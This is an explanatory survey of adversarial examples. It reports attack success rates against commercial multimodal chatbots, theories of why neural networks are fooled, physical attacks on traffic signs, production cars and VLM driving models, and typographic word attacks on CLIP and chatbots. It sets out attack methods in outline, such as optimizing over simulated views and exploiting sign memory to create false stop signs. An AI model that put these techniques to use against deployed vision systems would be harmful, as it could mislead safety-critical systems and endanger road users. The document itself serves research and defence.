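| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

These successes were unlikely to be coincidences. The weakest attack in the comparison succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts on a slightly older group of commercial models, so unrelated pictures seldom get similar descriptions by chance. A low success rate is weak evidence of safety, however. The GPT-5.6 models seemed far more resistant than the others to the earlier attacks, but the new attack removed much of that advantage.

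The success rate depends heavily on how similar the descriptions have to be. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that another recent attack, tested on somewhat older commercial models, succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time when the required similarity was 0.9. It seems that attackers can often make a chatbot report the main subject of another picture but can rarely make it describe the whole scene. Both standards also count a description as a failure if it is wrong in a way the attacker did not intend, so they may understate how often an altered picture misleads the chatbot.

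*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) measured how much queries add to transfer. It used 100 pairs of pictures and a looser standard of 0.3, so its success rates are not comparable with those in the table. Without any queries to the target, the attack succeeded on 93% of pairs for GPT-5, 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 queries per picture, the rates rose to 97%, 85% and 70%. With only 100 pairs, some of these small gains could be due to chance. The high rates without queries show that an attacker may not need to contact the target while preparing the picture.

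Both experiments used a budget about 16 times the size of the change to the panda. Changes that large can show up as faint mottling in smooth areas such as sky, although the pictures still look much like the originals. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that their attack weakened with smaller budgets, so truly invisible changes are probably less of a threat to these chatbots than the highest figures suggest.

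Models also differ in how well they resist attacks. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), attacks aimed at a chosen target succeeded more than 45% of the time on the small open model Granite Vision with the larger budgets, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a picture matched its caption after both had been altered. Small versions of GPT-5 resisted these transferred attacks better than small versions of GPT-4.1.

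Ordinary image processing does not reliably remove the changes. Jia and colleagues saved their altered pictures as compressed JPEG files, which discards fine detail, and tested them on six commercial models. The attack's average success rate fell only from 85.5% to 80.3%. They also tried five other treatments. The most effective was a network designed to clean up altered images, and the attack still succeeded 58.7% of the time.

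## Why are image classifiers so easily misled?

The linear arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues shows how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in a score. It doesn't explain why a network gives weight to patterns people cannot see, or why separately trained networks often give weight to the same ones. Researchers have looked for the cause in the data, the geometry of images, the number of training examples and the way networks store features. The evidence fits a mixture of causes better than any single one.

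### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples exploit features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero over all images. Suppose there are only two classes, with *y* = +1 for a cat and *y* = −1 for a dog. A feature *f* is useful if it tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is also robust if that remains true after an attacker has made the most damaging change that the budget allows to every image:

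useful: average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero

robust: average of the lowest *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*) within the budget is above zero

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make it point to the wrong label. Suppose each feature has a score that is positive when it points to the correct animal and negative when it points to the wrong one. Ear shape averages 0.5, and an attacker can lower that only to 0.4. A faint pattern in the fur averages 0.6, but the attacker can lower that to −0.4, so it points to the wrong animal. The fur pattern is the better predictor on normal images, so ordinary training tends to make the classifier use it.

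To find out whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the normal pictures.
2. They gave every training picture a new label. In one version they chose it at random, and in the other they always used the next class on the list, so birds became "cat" and cats became "deer".
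3. They altered each picture slightly so that the network would give it the new label. The typical change to a pixel value was about two steps in 255, and a person would still see the original object.
4. They trained a new network from scratch, using only the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. They tested the new network on normal pictures with the correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of the normal pictures right in the random version and 43.7% in the version with shifted labels. Guessing would score 10%, and a network with normal training scored 95.3%.

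In the second, more surprising result, every training picture labelled "cat" showed a bird, and every picture of a cat was labelled "deer", yet the network often labelled new pictures of cats correctly. A person who learned from the same pictures would call the next cat a deer. The network must have learned something about cats from the nearly invisible changes to the pictures of birds. It could not have learned this from a meaningless quirk of the first network, which is how many researchers had regarded adversarial examples.

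A weakness of the random version is that the alterations might also have added faint traces of robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of an 88% score. The shifted version controls for this, since its visible features consistently point to the wrong label. Repeats of it have produced quite different scores, with 33.4% in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) and 21.9% in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). Both are well above chance, so the effect seems real, but its size depends on the details of the training and the attack.

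Shared features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five designs on the altered pictures with shifted labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from those pictures.

### Quirks of a single network

Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that an attacker can also succeed without using any shared feature. Nakkiran looked for changes that would make one network misclassify an image while ten others, trained in the same way, still classified it correctly. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, allowing changes of up to 8 steps in 255.

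| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After training on the altered pictures: gives normal pictures their correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After training on the altered pictures: gives normal pictures the shifted label | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's alterations, the new network learned, as a person would have, that things which look like cats are "deer". The alterations had fooled the first network but contained nothing useful about the new class.

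Nakkiran also built a task without non-robust features to exploit. Each picture was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and a simple rule could still classify the pictures correctly after every pixel changed by 0.9. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 examples, including the wrong labels, gave a different answer for almost every test picture when the pixels changed by only 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. Memorising the mislabelled pictures had bent the boundary between the classes so that it passed close to nearly every picture.

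Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the quirks would not end the problem. They also noted that a new network learned nothing from the examples that didn't transfer, as their account of transfer predicts.

Crawford and colleagues later measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked how much each successful attack moved the average output of four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. The last column below gives the share of successful attacks that moved this average by less than a tenth of its usual difference between pictures of the two classes.

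| Largest change, in steps of 255 | Pictures the attacked network still got right | Successful attacks that barely affected the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The smallest successful changes therefore exploit mostly quirks, and larger ones mostly features that the networks share. The measure assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, which may not hold for every design. But the two kinds of example also behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. About 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label, while about 86% of those made by Nakkiran's method went back to the right one.

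Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the weights shift slightly, affected only one of the two weaknesses. With one-step changes, it cut the share of quirks from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to exploit a shared feature stayed at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference suggests that adversarial examples do not all have the same cause.

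### What the hidden features are

A non-robust feature might be an accident of how the pictures were collected, such as a trace left by one kind of camera, or a small piece of something people do see, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer and colleagues looked for the second kind. They took networks that should have learned only non-robust features, having been trained on altered pictures with new labels, and tested them on pictures constructed so that only robust features were useful. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

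On CIFAR-10, the network from the random-label version got 21% to 23% of these pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. The network from the shifted-label version got 11% to 14%. On larger photographs in nine classes, where chance is about 11%, the random-label network got 24% to 31% and the shifted-label network got 22% to 24%. So at least some of the hidden features are tied to visible ones, which the researchers call being "entangled". The scores are low enough that accidents of the data could also play a large part.

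In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned how useful the hidden features are. They made one set of pictures with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each set with labels, as usual, and with three methods that need no labels: matching two versions of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then tested how well a simple classifier could sort normal pictures using what each network had learned.

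On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the accuracy of normal training pictures with every training method tested. Non-robust features worked well when the training used labels, but kept only 31% under the worst of the other methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that happen to suit one kind of training and contain little information about the objects themselves.

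Non-robust features extracted from a network trained with labels did not carry over to other training methods. This was probably not just because they came from that kind of network, since features from label-free networks did not carry over to other methods either. Adversarial examples followed the same pattern, transferring well between three different designs trained with labels but poorly between two networks of the same design when only one had learned from labels.

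This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. A feature can help a classifier pick the right label without being useful for every purpose, and an attacker only needs the classifier to depend on it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats it as an open question in philosophy whether such features are "real" aspects of the world that people fail to notice.

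### Rare errors that are always close

Another explanation would apply even if every feature were robust. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) replaced photographs with points on two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point had 500 coordinates instead of the usual three, and a network had to decide which sphere it was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But when the researchers searched outwards from random points on the inner sphere, they found a mistake at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

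This happens because nearly all the points on a sphere with many dimensions lie close to the equator, whichever direction one calls "up". The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1 ÷ √500, or 0.045. Suppose a model gets 1% of the points wrong, all in a cap around the north pole, as far as possible from everything else. To contain 1% of the sphere, the cap has to extend down to a height of about 0.10, so most points are a short step away from it.

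Gilmer and colleagues proved that no model can do better than this. If *n* is the number of coordinates, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

*z* ÷ √*n*

where *z* depends on the error rate and rises very slowly as errors become rarer. It is 2.33 for an error rate of 1% and 4.75 for one in a million. With 500 coordinates, the distances are 0.10 and 0.21. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles the distance an attacker has to cover.

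Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so this formula doesn't directly give a limit for real classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the result a warning about geometry and says it probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Too few examples

The spheres also show that a shortage of data can leave a network open to attack. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose design suited the task. With an unlimited supply of points, it learned a perfect rule, so there were no misclassified points for an attacker to find. With one million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but it had learned wrong values for 325 of the 500 numbers that set the shape of its boundary. The effects of these wrong values cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could look for the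 rare points where they added up.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) gives a mathematical example in which a single training image is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning one that also resists attacks takes a number of images that grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to resist attacks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than on normal images.

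Not all of the extra images need labels. A robust model must classify an image correctly and keep the same classification when the image changes slightly, but only the first requirement needs labels for training. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* to improve robustness on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

More data doesn't always narrow the gap in error rates between robust and ordinary models, though. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for some simple models, this gap on normal data can grow before it starts to shrink.

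A shortage of data fits well with the existence of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a model that has to ignore those features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images. But a shortage cannot explain their relabelling experiment, because patterns that appeared by chance in one training set would not have helped the new network label unseen images.

### Too many features in too little space

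The newest of the main explanations concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature as a direction in the space those numbers define. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and a change in one feature will slightly change the reading of others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The overlaps rarely matter because most features are absent from most images.

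An attacker can exploit small overlaps between the directions a network uses to represent different features. Suppose 100 features unrelated to cats each overlap the "cat" direction by 0.05. Raising one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the reading for "cat", but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. The network then registers a cat because of many small changes that have no visible connection with cats, which may be why the alterations look like noise.

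*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first showed the link between superposition and adversarial examples in very small networks, but was cautious about how far it explained adversarial examples in practice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggested that superposition might be the main cause. Gorton and Lewis tested a network that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then recovered them. When they made the features rarer, the network packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. It packed in fewer when they trained it to resist attacks.

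Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence that superposition makes ResNet18, a real image classifier, vulnerable to attack. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the classifier's internal values down into separate features. This worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained to resist attacks, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from about 126 to 351. However, Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the amount of superposition in ResNet18, so they could not show that it caused the weakness.

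Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In a small artificial task, they gave the network as many internal numbers as there were classes, so the directions representing its features did not have to overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer numbers, attacks did succeed. The share that also fooled other networks was 5% when the data left each network free to arrange its features differently, and 98% when patterns in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

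Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and used the overlaps between the ten classes to predict the side effects of each attack. For example, an attack that changed the network's answer from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the final layer had to fit the ten classes into two numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten numbers it was only 0.16, even though the attacks measured had succeeded. Overlap between the classes can therefore make a network vulnerable, but networks with little overlap in the final layer have other weaknesses. The researchers describe superposition as a sufficient cause but not a necessary one.

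Superposition and non-robust features may partly be two descriptions of the same thing. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. After training to resist attacks, the network had dropped exactly the 70 faint features, so it had fewer to represent in the same space. This clean split is not very surprising, because the strong features were 30 times the size of the faint ones. Features in real images rarely divide so neatly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, notes that the formula for attacking overlapping features doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the weakness.

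### Do people share the weakness?

If adversarial changes contain real information about the new label, they might affect people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurred the edges of the picture, much as the eye does, and then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. The changes were large enough for people to notice (32 steps out of 255), but a person with enough time would still see the original object.

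Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 0.07 seconds, followed by flashes of random pattern, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". For some pictures, the researchers turned the alteration upside down before adding it. If the alterations only made pictures harder to see, the upside-down ones should have caused as many mistakes. The researchers also used pictures that matched neither label, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog", to test whether the alteration could influence which of two wrong answers people chose.

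Elsayed and colleagues found that the adversarial changes influenced people's choices. This supports the view that some of the patterns are meaningful, but it does not show that people are as easy to fool as networks. The changes were 32 times as large as those to the panda, and the researchers kept the viewing time short to make small effects measurable. This also gave the brain little time to use feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

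*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a different test, in which people had to guess the label that a computer had given to an adversarial image. They did much better than chance on most of the images. But a person can guess the computer's label without being fooled by the image, for example by noticing that a pattern looks slightly like a baseball.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

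Most of these accounts can explain why adversarial examples exist, so that fact alone is not enough to choose between them. But each also makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Account | Distinctive prediction |
| --- | --- |
| Non-robust features | A new network can learn to label normal pictures from the alterations alone |
| Quirks of one network | Some attacks fail on a second network trained in the same way |
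| Geometry | A model can become much harder to attack only by making fewer ordinary errors |
| Too little data | With enough examples, accuracy under attack catches up with ordinary accuracy |
| Superposition | The overlaps between features determine an attack's side effects on other labels |

The geometric prediction does badly on real photographs. Crawford and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained to resist attacks. The resistant network was less accurate on normal pictures, at 87.8% compared with 94.1%. But when an attacker could change each pixel value by 8 steps, the resistant network still got 61.6% right, while the ordinary network got 0.7%. Ordinary networks are therefore far from whatever limit geometry sets for photographs.

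The prediction about data is harder to test, because nobody knows how many images would be enough. Attackers can still fool models like CLIP, which were trained on larger collections, so more images alone have not been enough. But the theory mainly concerns models trained to resist attacks, and CLIP was not trained to do this.

A decisive test of whether superposition makes classifiers vulnerable would reduce the overlaps throughout a full-sized classifier, without changing its training data or accuracy, and check whether attacks became harder. Stevinson and colleagues could control the overlaps only in the final layer, and representing ten classes with only two numbers also cut the network's accuracy from 89% to 59%.

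## Do altered objects fool working systems outside the laboratory?

The attacks described so far change the pixel values in an image file. Someone who wants to mislead a car or a security camera usually can't reach its files, so they have to alter something the camera will see. Researchers have made objects that fool a familiar classifier from most viewpoints, but products have been harder to fool. When one team tried published attacks on the traffic-sign recognition in four recent cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed every time. A cruder method, writing a misleading word beside an object, has fooled many vision-language models, including commercial ones.

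### What a physical attack has to survive

An altered file reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it, but an altered object reaches it only through a camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists conditions that can interfere with a physical attack. Distance and angle change as the camera moves, and light and weather vary. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and the attacker controls the object but not its background. Cameras may also miss very faint changes, so most physical attacks use visible ones, although people can still recognise the object.

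Attacks computed for one exact picture cope badly with all this. A printed adversarial picture can still fool a classifier when someone photographs it straight on, but small changes in viewpoint often undo the effect. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by including the changes in the calculation. Their program simulates how the object would look under randomly chosen conditions, such as a different angle, distance or light. It uses the gradient to adjust the object's surface so that the target label becomes more likely, then repeats the process many times with new conditions. Write *x*′ for the altered object, *v*(*x*′) for one simulated view of it, and *P* for the probability the model gives the target label. The program tries to

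make the average of ln *P*(*v*(*x*′)) over many views as large as possible, while keeping *x*′ similar to the original

Suppose there are only three views. One pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% from the front but only 5% from each side, so its average logarithm is (−0.01 − 3.00 − 3.00) ÷ 3, or about −2.0. Another pattern gives 70% from all three views, for an average of −0.36. The program chooses the second pattern, despite its lower probability from the front, because the logarithm heavily penalises probabilities close to zero. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of conditions generally required a larger change to the object.

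### Early demonstrations on classifiers

Athalye and colleagues used this method to make a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier Inception-v3 would label "rifle", a randomly chosen target. They photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled only two correctly. It labelled an unaltered print of the turtle correctly. A baseball with the target label "espresso" fooled the classifier less often, with 59 photographs labelled "espresso" and ten labelled correctly. In simulations of 200 pairings of an object and a target label, the success rate averaged 83% but varied widely between pairings.

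An attacker can also add something to the scene without altering the object. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed patch that makes a classifier give a chosen label wherever the patch appears in the picture. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the patch was also on the table, VGG16 labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

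The researchers had computed the patch over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so its effect did not depend on what else was in view. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues suggested that a classifier, which must give one label to a picture of several things, learns to respond to whatever stands out most, and that the patch stands out more than any real object. But VGG16 was one of the models they had used to design the patch. The patch had some effect on another developer's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

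Eykholt and colleagues tested attacks on road signs, where a mistake could cause a crash. They put stickers resembling street art on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. The classifier did so in all 15 photographs taken from different distances and angles, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from video shot from a car driving towards the sign at up to 20 mph. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of photographs and 87.5% of frames.

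The researchers had built both classifiers themselves, so they knew every weight. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With less careful cropping, the stickers produced the label the researchers had chosen about 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, though the classifiers still gave some wrong label at least 90% of the time.

### What a moving car sees

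A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, so an error in a few frames may not matter. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* after photographing printed stop signs from two distances. At half a metre, the detector YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but 29% of those altered with a many-step gradient attack. At 1.5 metres it found 28% and 27%, so the alteration had almost no effect.

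This was a weak test of the danger because YOLO already missed most of the unaltered signs at the greater distance, and the researchers had computed each alteration for a single picture rather than for many simulated views. Distance did not always protect the model, since one alteration made for a classifier worked better at 1.5 metres than at half a metre, probably because its pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make an object that misled a model under most viewing conditions. Researchers soon did so for classifiers, with the turtle and the marked stop sign.

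But a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from the stop-sign study. Both found the marked signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping the signs by hand in the earlier study had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own boxes, and their position and size vary from frame to frame, which could disrupt the pattern. However, the stickers had been designed for other models, so their failure did not show that detectors were immune.

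Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) that they had now fooled both detectors themselves, including with physical objects, though the changes had to be large. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues then answered the sceptics in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) by redesigning their attack for a newer version of YOLO. This version considers 1,805 possible boxes in each picture, and a stop sign goes undetected only if its score falls below the detection threshold in every box, so the attack repeatedly lowers whichever score is highest. The table shows how often each detector missed the sign.

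| Altered sign and detector | Frames missed indoors | Frames missed outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poster, tested on YOLO | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Stickers, tested on YOLO | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Poster, tested on Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |

The researchers designed the poster for YOLO, so the last row measures how well the attack transfers to a different detector. The attack was no less effective on that detector indoors, but it lost almost half its effect outdoors.

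These results showed that physical objects can fool detectors, but not that they would fool a car in traffic. The attack worked up to 30 feet from the sign, which a car at 25 mph covers in less than a second. To hide the sign from a moving car, an attack would have to work from much further away, before the car needed to brake. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on moving vehicles to later work.

### Published attacks on cars in production

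*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving conditions, and described this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. The result does not show how many other cars are vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four of the following five cars, from the 2023 and 2024 model years: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which model they had left out or which result belonged to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

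Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: RP2 (by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that they worked about as well as reported, or better, on models whose weights were known. They designed each attack on two research detectors, then tried the altered signs on the cars without any knowledge of the cars' software. Three attacks, two detectors and five combinations of car and sign made 30 tests, each repeated three times.

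| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Tests in which it hid the sign from a car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks were on the production car that recognised both kinds of sign, and each hid the stop sign from it in all three runs. The same car recognised the altered speed-limit signs every time. The researchers reported the stop-sign weakness to the car's maker.

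Published transfer rates were a poor guide to which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, and its designers had reported a success on a commercial car, but it failed in every run here. RP2 had the lowest rate and fooled a car completely. Testing an attack on research models, even several of them, therefore reveals little about how a particular product will respond.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold under all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumes that one model represents each brand's whole range.

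The tests also took place on the roof of a car park, in bright afternoon sun and, for safety, at 5 mph. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign, so it had more than 20 seconds to recognise the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph. The low speed may therefore have made the cars look more resistant than they are in traffic. The tests measured whether the car displayed the sign to its driver at the right time, so the results do not show how an automated driving system would have reacted.

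### Cars that remember a sign

Memory may explain part of the gap between research models and cars. Wang and colleagues placed an ordinary sign in view of each car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the sign's location. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present because they stored its type and location until they had passed it. Ordinary object tracking usually drops an object within about three seconds.

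For an attacker who wants to hide a sign, this makes the task much harder. If the car recognises the sign even briefly, it will remember it, so the attack has to work all the way along the approach. For an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, a brief success is enough. Suppose the approach consists of *m* stretches of road, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and the attack's success rates in them are *f*₁ to *f*ₘ. The chances of success over the whole approach are then

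hiding a real sign: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

An attack that works half the time in every stretch gives these results:

| Number of stretches | Hiding a real sign | Creating a false sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% |

Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks on research models with known weights. RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames but only 6.6% of approaches. The corresponding rates were 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB, and 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE. An attack can fail over a whole approach because it works poorly at one range of distances. FTE hid the sign in 89% of frames within five metres, but in only 3% between 15 and 20 metres.

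With memory included, SIB's false stop signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6% on a known model and 64.2% on unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not try false signs on the four cars, so these rates are predictions. They suggest that testing only hidden signs could make a car seem safer than it is, because the memory that protects it against a hidden sign would also preserve a false one.

The formulas multiply the success rates as if each stretch were independent. But a detector fooled at 20 metres may be more likely to be fooled at 15, which would make hiding a sign easier than the formulas predict.

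Memory also can't explain all the results on the cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences in the cameras, training data or recognition models probably matter too, but manufacturers keep these secret. Stored maps are an unlikely explanation, since the researchers put up the signs temporarily on a roof, where no map would show them.

### Driving models that use language

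Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to describe the road and recommend an action. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari et al., 2026) compared attacks on three openly available research models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, using patches placed on roadside advertising in a driving simulator. In one scene, the attack was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and in the other, steering towards a concrete barrier.

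The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without an attack. The errors typically lasted for six to eight frames in a row, taken half a second apart, so requiring several frames in a row to agree would not have removed them. The patches also made the models less likely to mention the pedestrian. Dolphins did so in 92.3% of ordinary frames and 21.2% of attacked ones. LeapVAD's rate fell less, from 94.6% to 48.2%, but it often recommended the wrong action even when it had detected the danger.

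The three overall success rates are too close to rank the models with confidence. OmniDrive appears most vulnerable in the study's analysis by distance but least vulnerable in the overall figures. In the companion study described earlier, Fernandez and colleagues found that patches made for one of these models still misled another in 65% to 79% of frames.

These rates are far higher than those for the production cars, but the tests were much easier for the attacker. The researchers worked entirely in simulation and could send each model thousands of queries while designing a patch. To make the patches robust, they varied the brightness by no more than 10% and shifted the picture by a few pixels, much less than conditions vary between a sunny afternoon and a wet evening. The models are research systems that rely on a single camera. The results are a reason to test such models carefully before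 putting them in cars, but they don't give a failure rate for any car on the road.

### Written words that override the object

Unlike the attacks above, which all require someone to compute a pattern, a typographic attack only requires a word. If someone puts a note reading "taxi" next to a clock, a vision-language model may output "taxi". According to *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), Goh and colleagues first described the effect in 2021, when they showed that a misleading label could make CLIP classify a picture by the label instead of the object.

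The weakness comes from CLIP's training on captioned pictures. A picture that contains the word "taxi" is likely to have a caption about taxis, so CLIP can use the word as a shortcut instead of recognizing the object. It has no separate step for checking whether a word names the object or just appears beside it.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word on it. They also tested copies of the photographs with the writing covered. Models had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. Across 99 models that match pictures to text, the visible writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table includes one of these models (a version of CLIP) and several chatbot models given the same choice.

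| Model | Writing covered | Writing visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, large version | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion weights | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

This version of CLIP chose the written word about two times in three. Guessing would give 50%, so the text misled the model rather than just making it uncertain. Both LLaVA models process pictures with the same version of CLIP, yet the larger one was right far more often. Information about the object must therefore survive in CLIP's output, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. One CLIP design scored anywhere from 68% to 92% on the attacked photographs, depending on which collection of images and captions it was trained on.

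By these figures, the best chatbot models of 2024 and 2025 had nearly overcome the simple version of the attack, but more carefully chosen words still work. Lu, Yin and Huang tested GPT-4.1 mini on three kinds of attack. It answered 99.1% of questions correctly when the misleading word was handwritten on a note, and 86.8% when the text was designed to blend into the scene. When another AI model wrote misleading text for the specific picture and question, it got 54.8% right. A smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 89.7%, 71.9% and 17.1% on the same three attacks. Some of the questions may have been harder to begin with, so the attacks may not account for every error.

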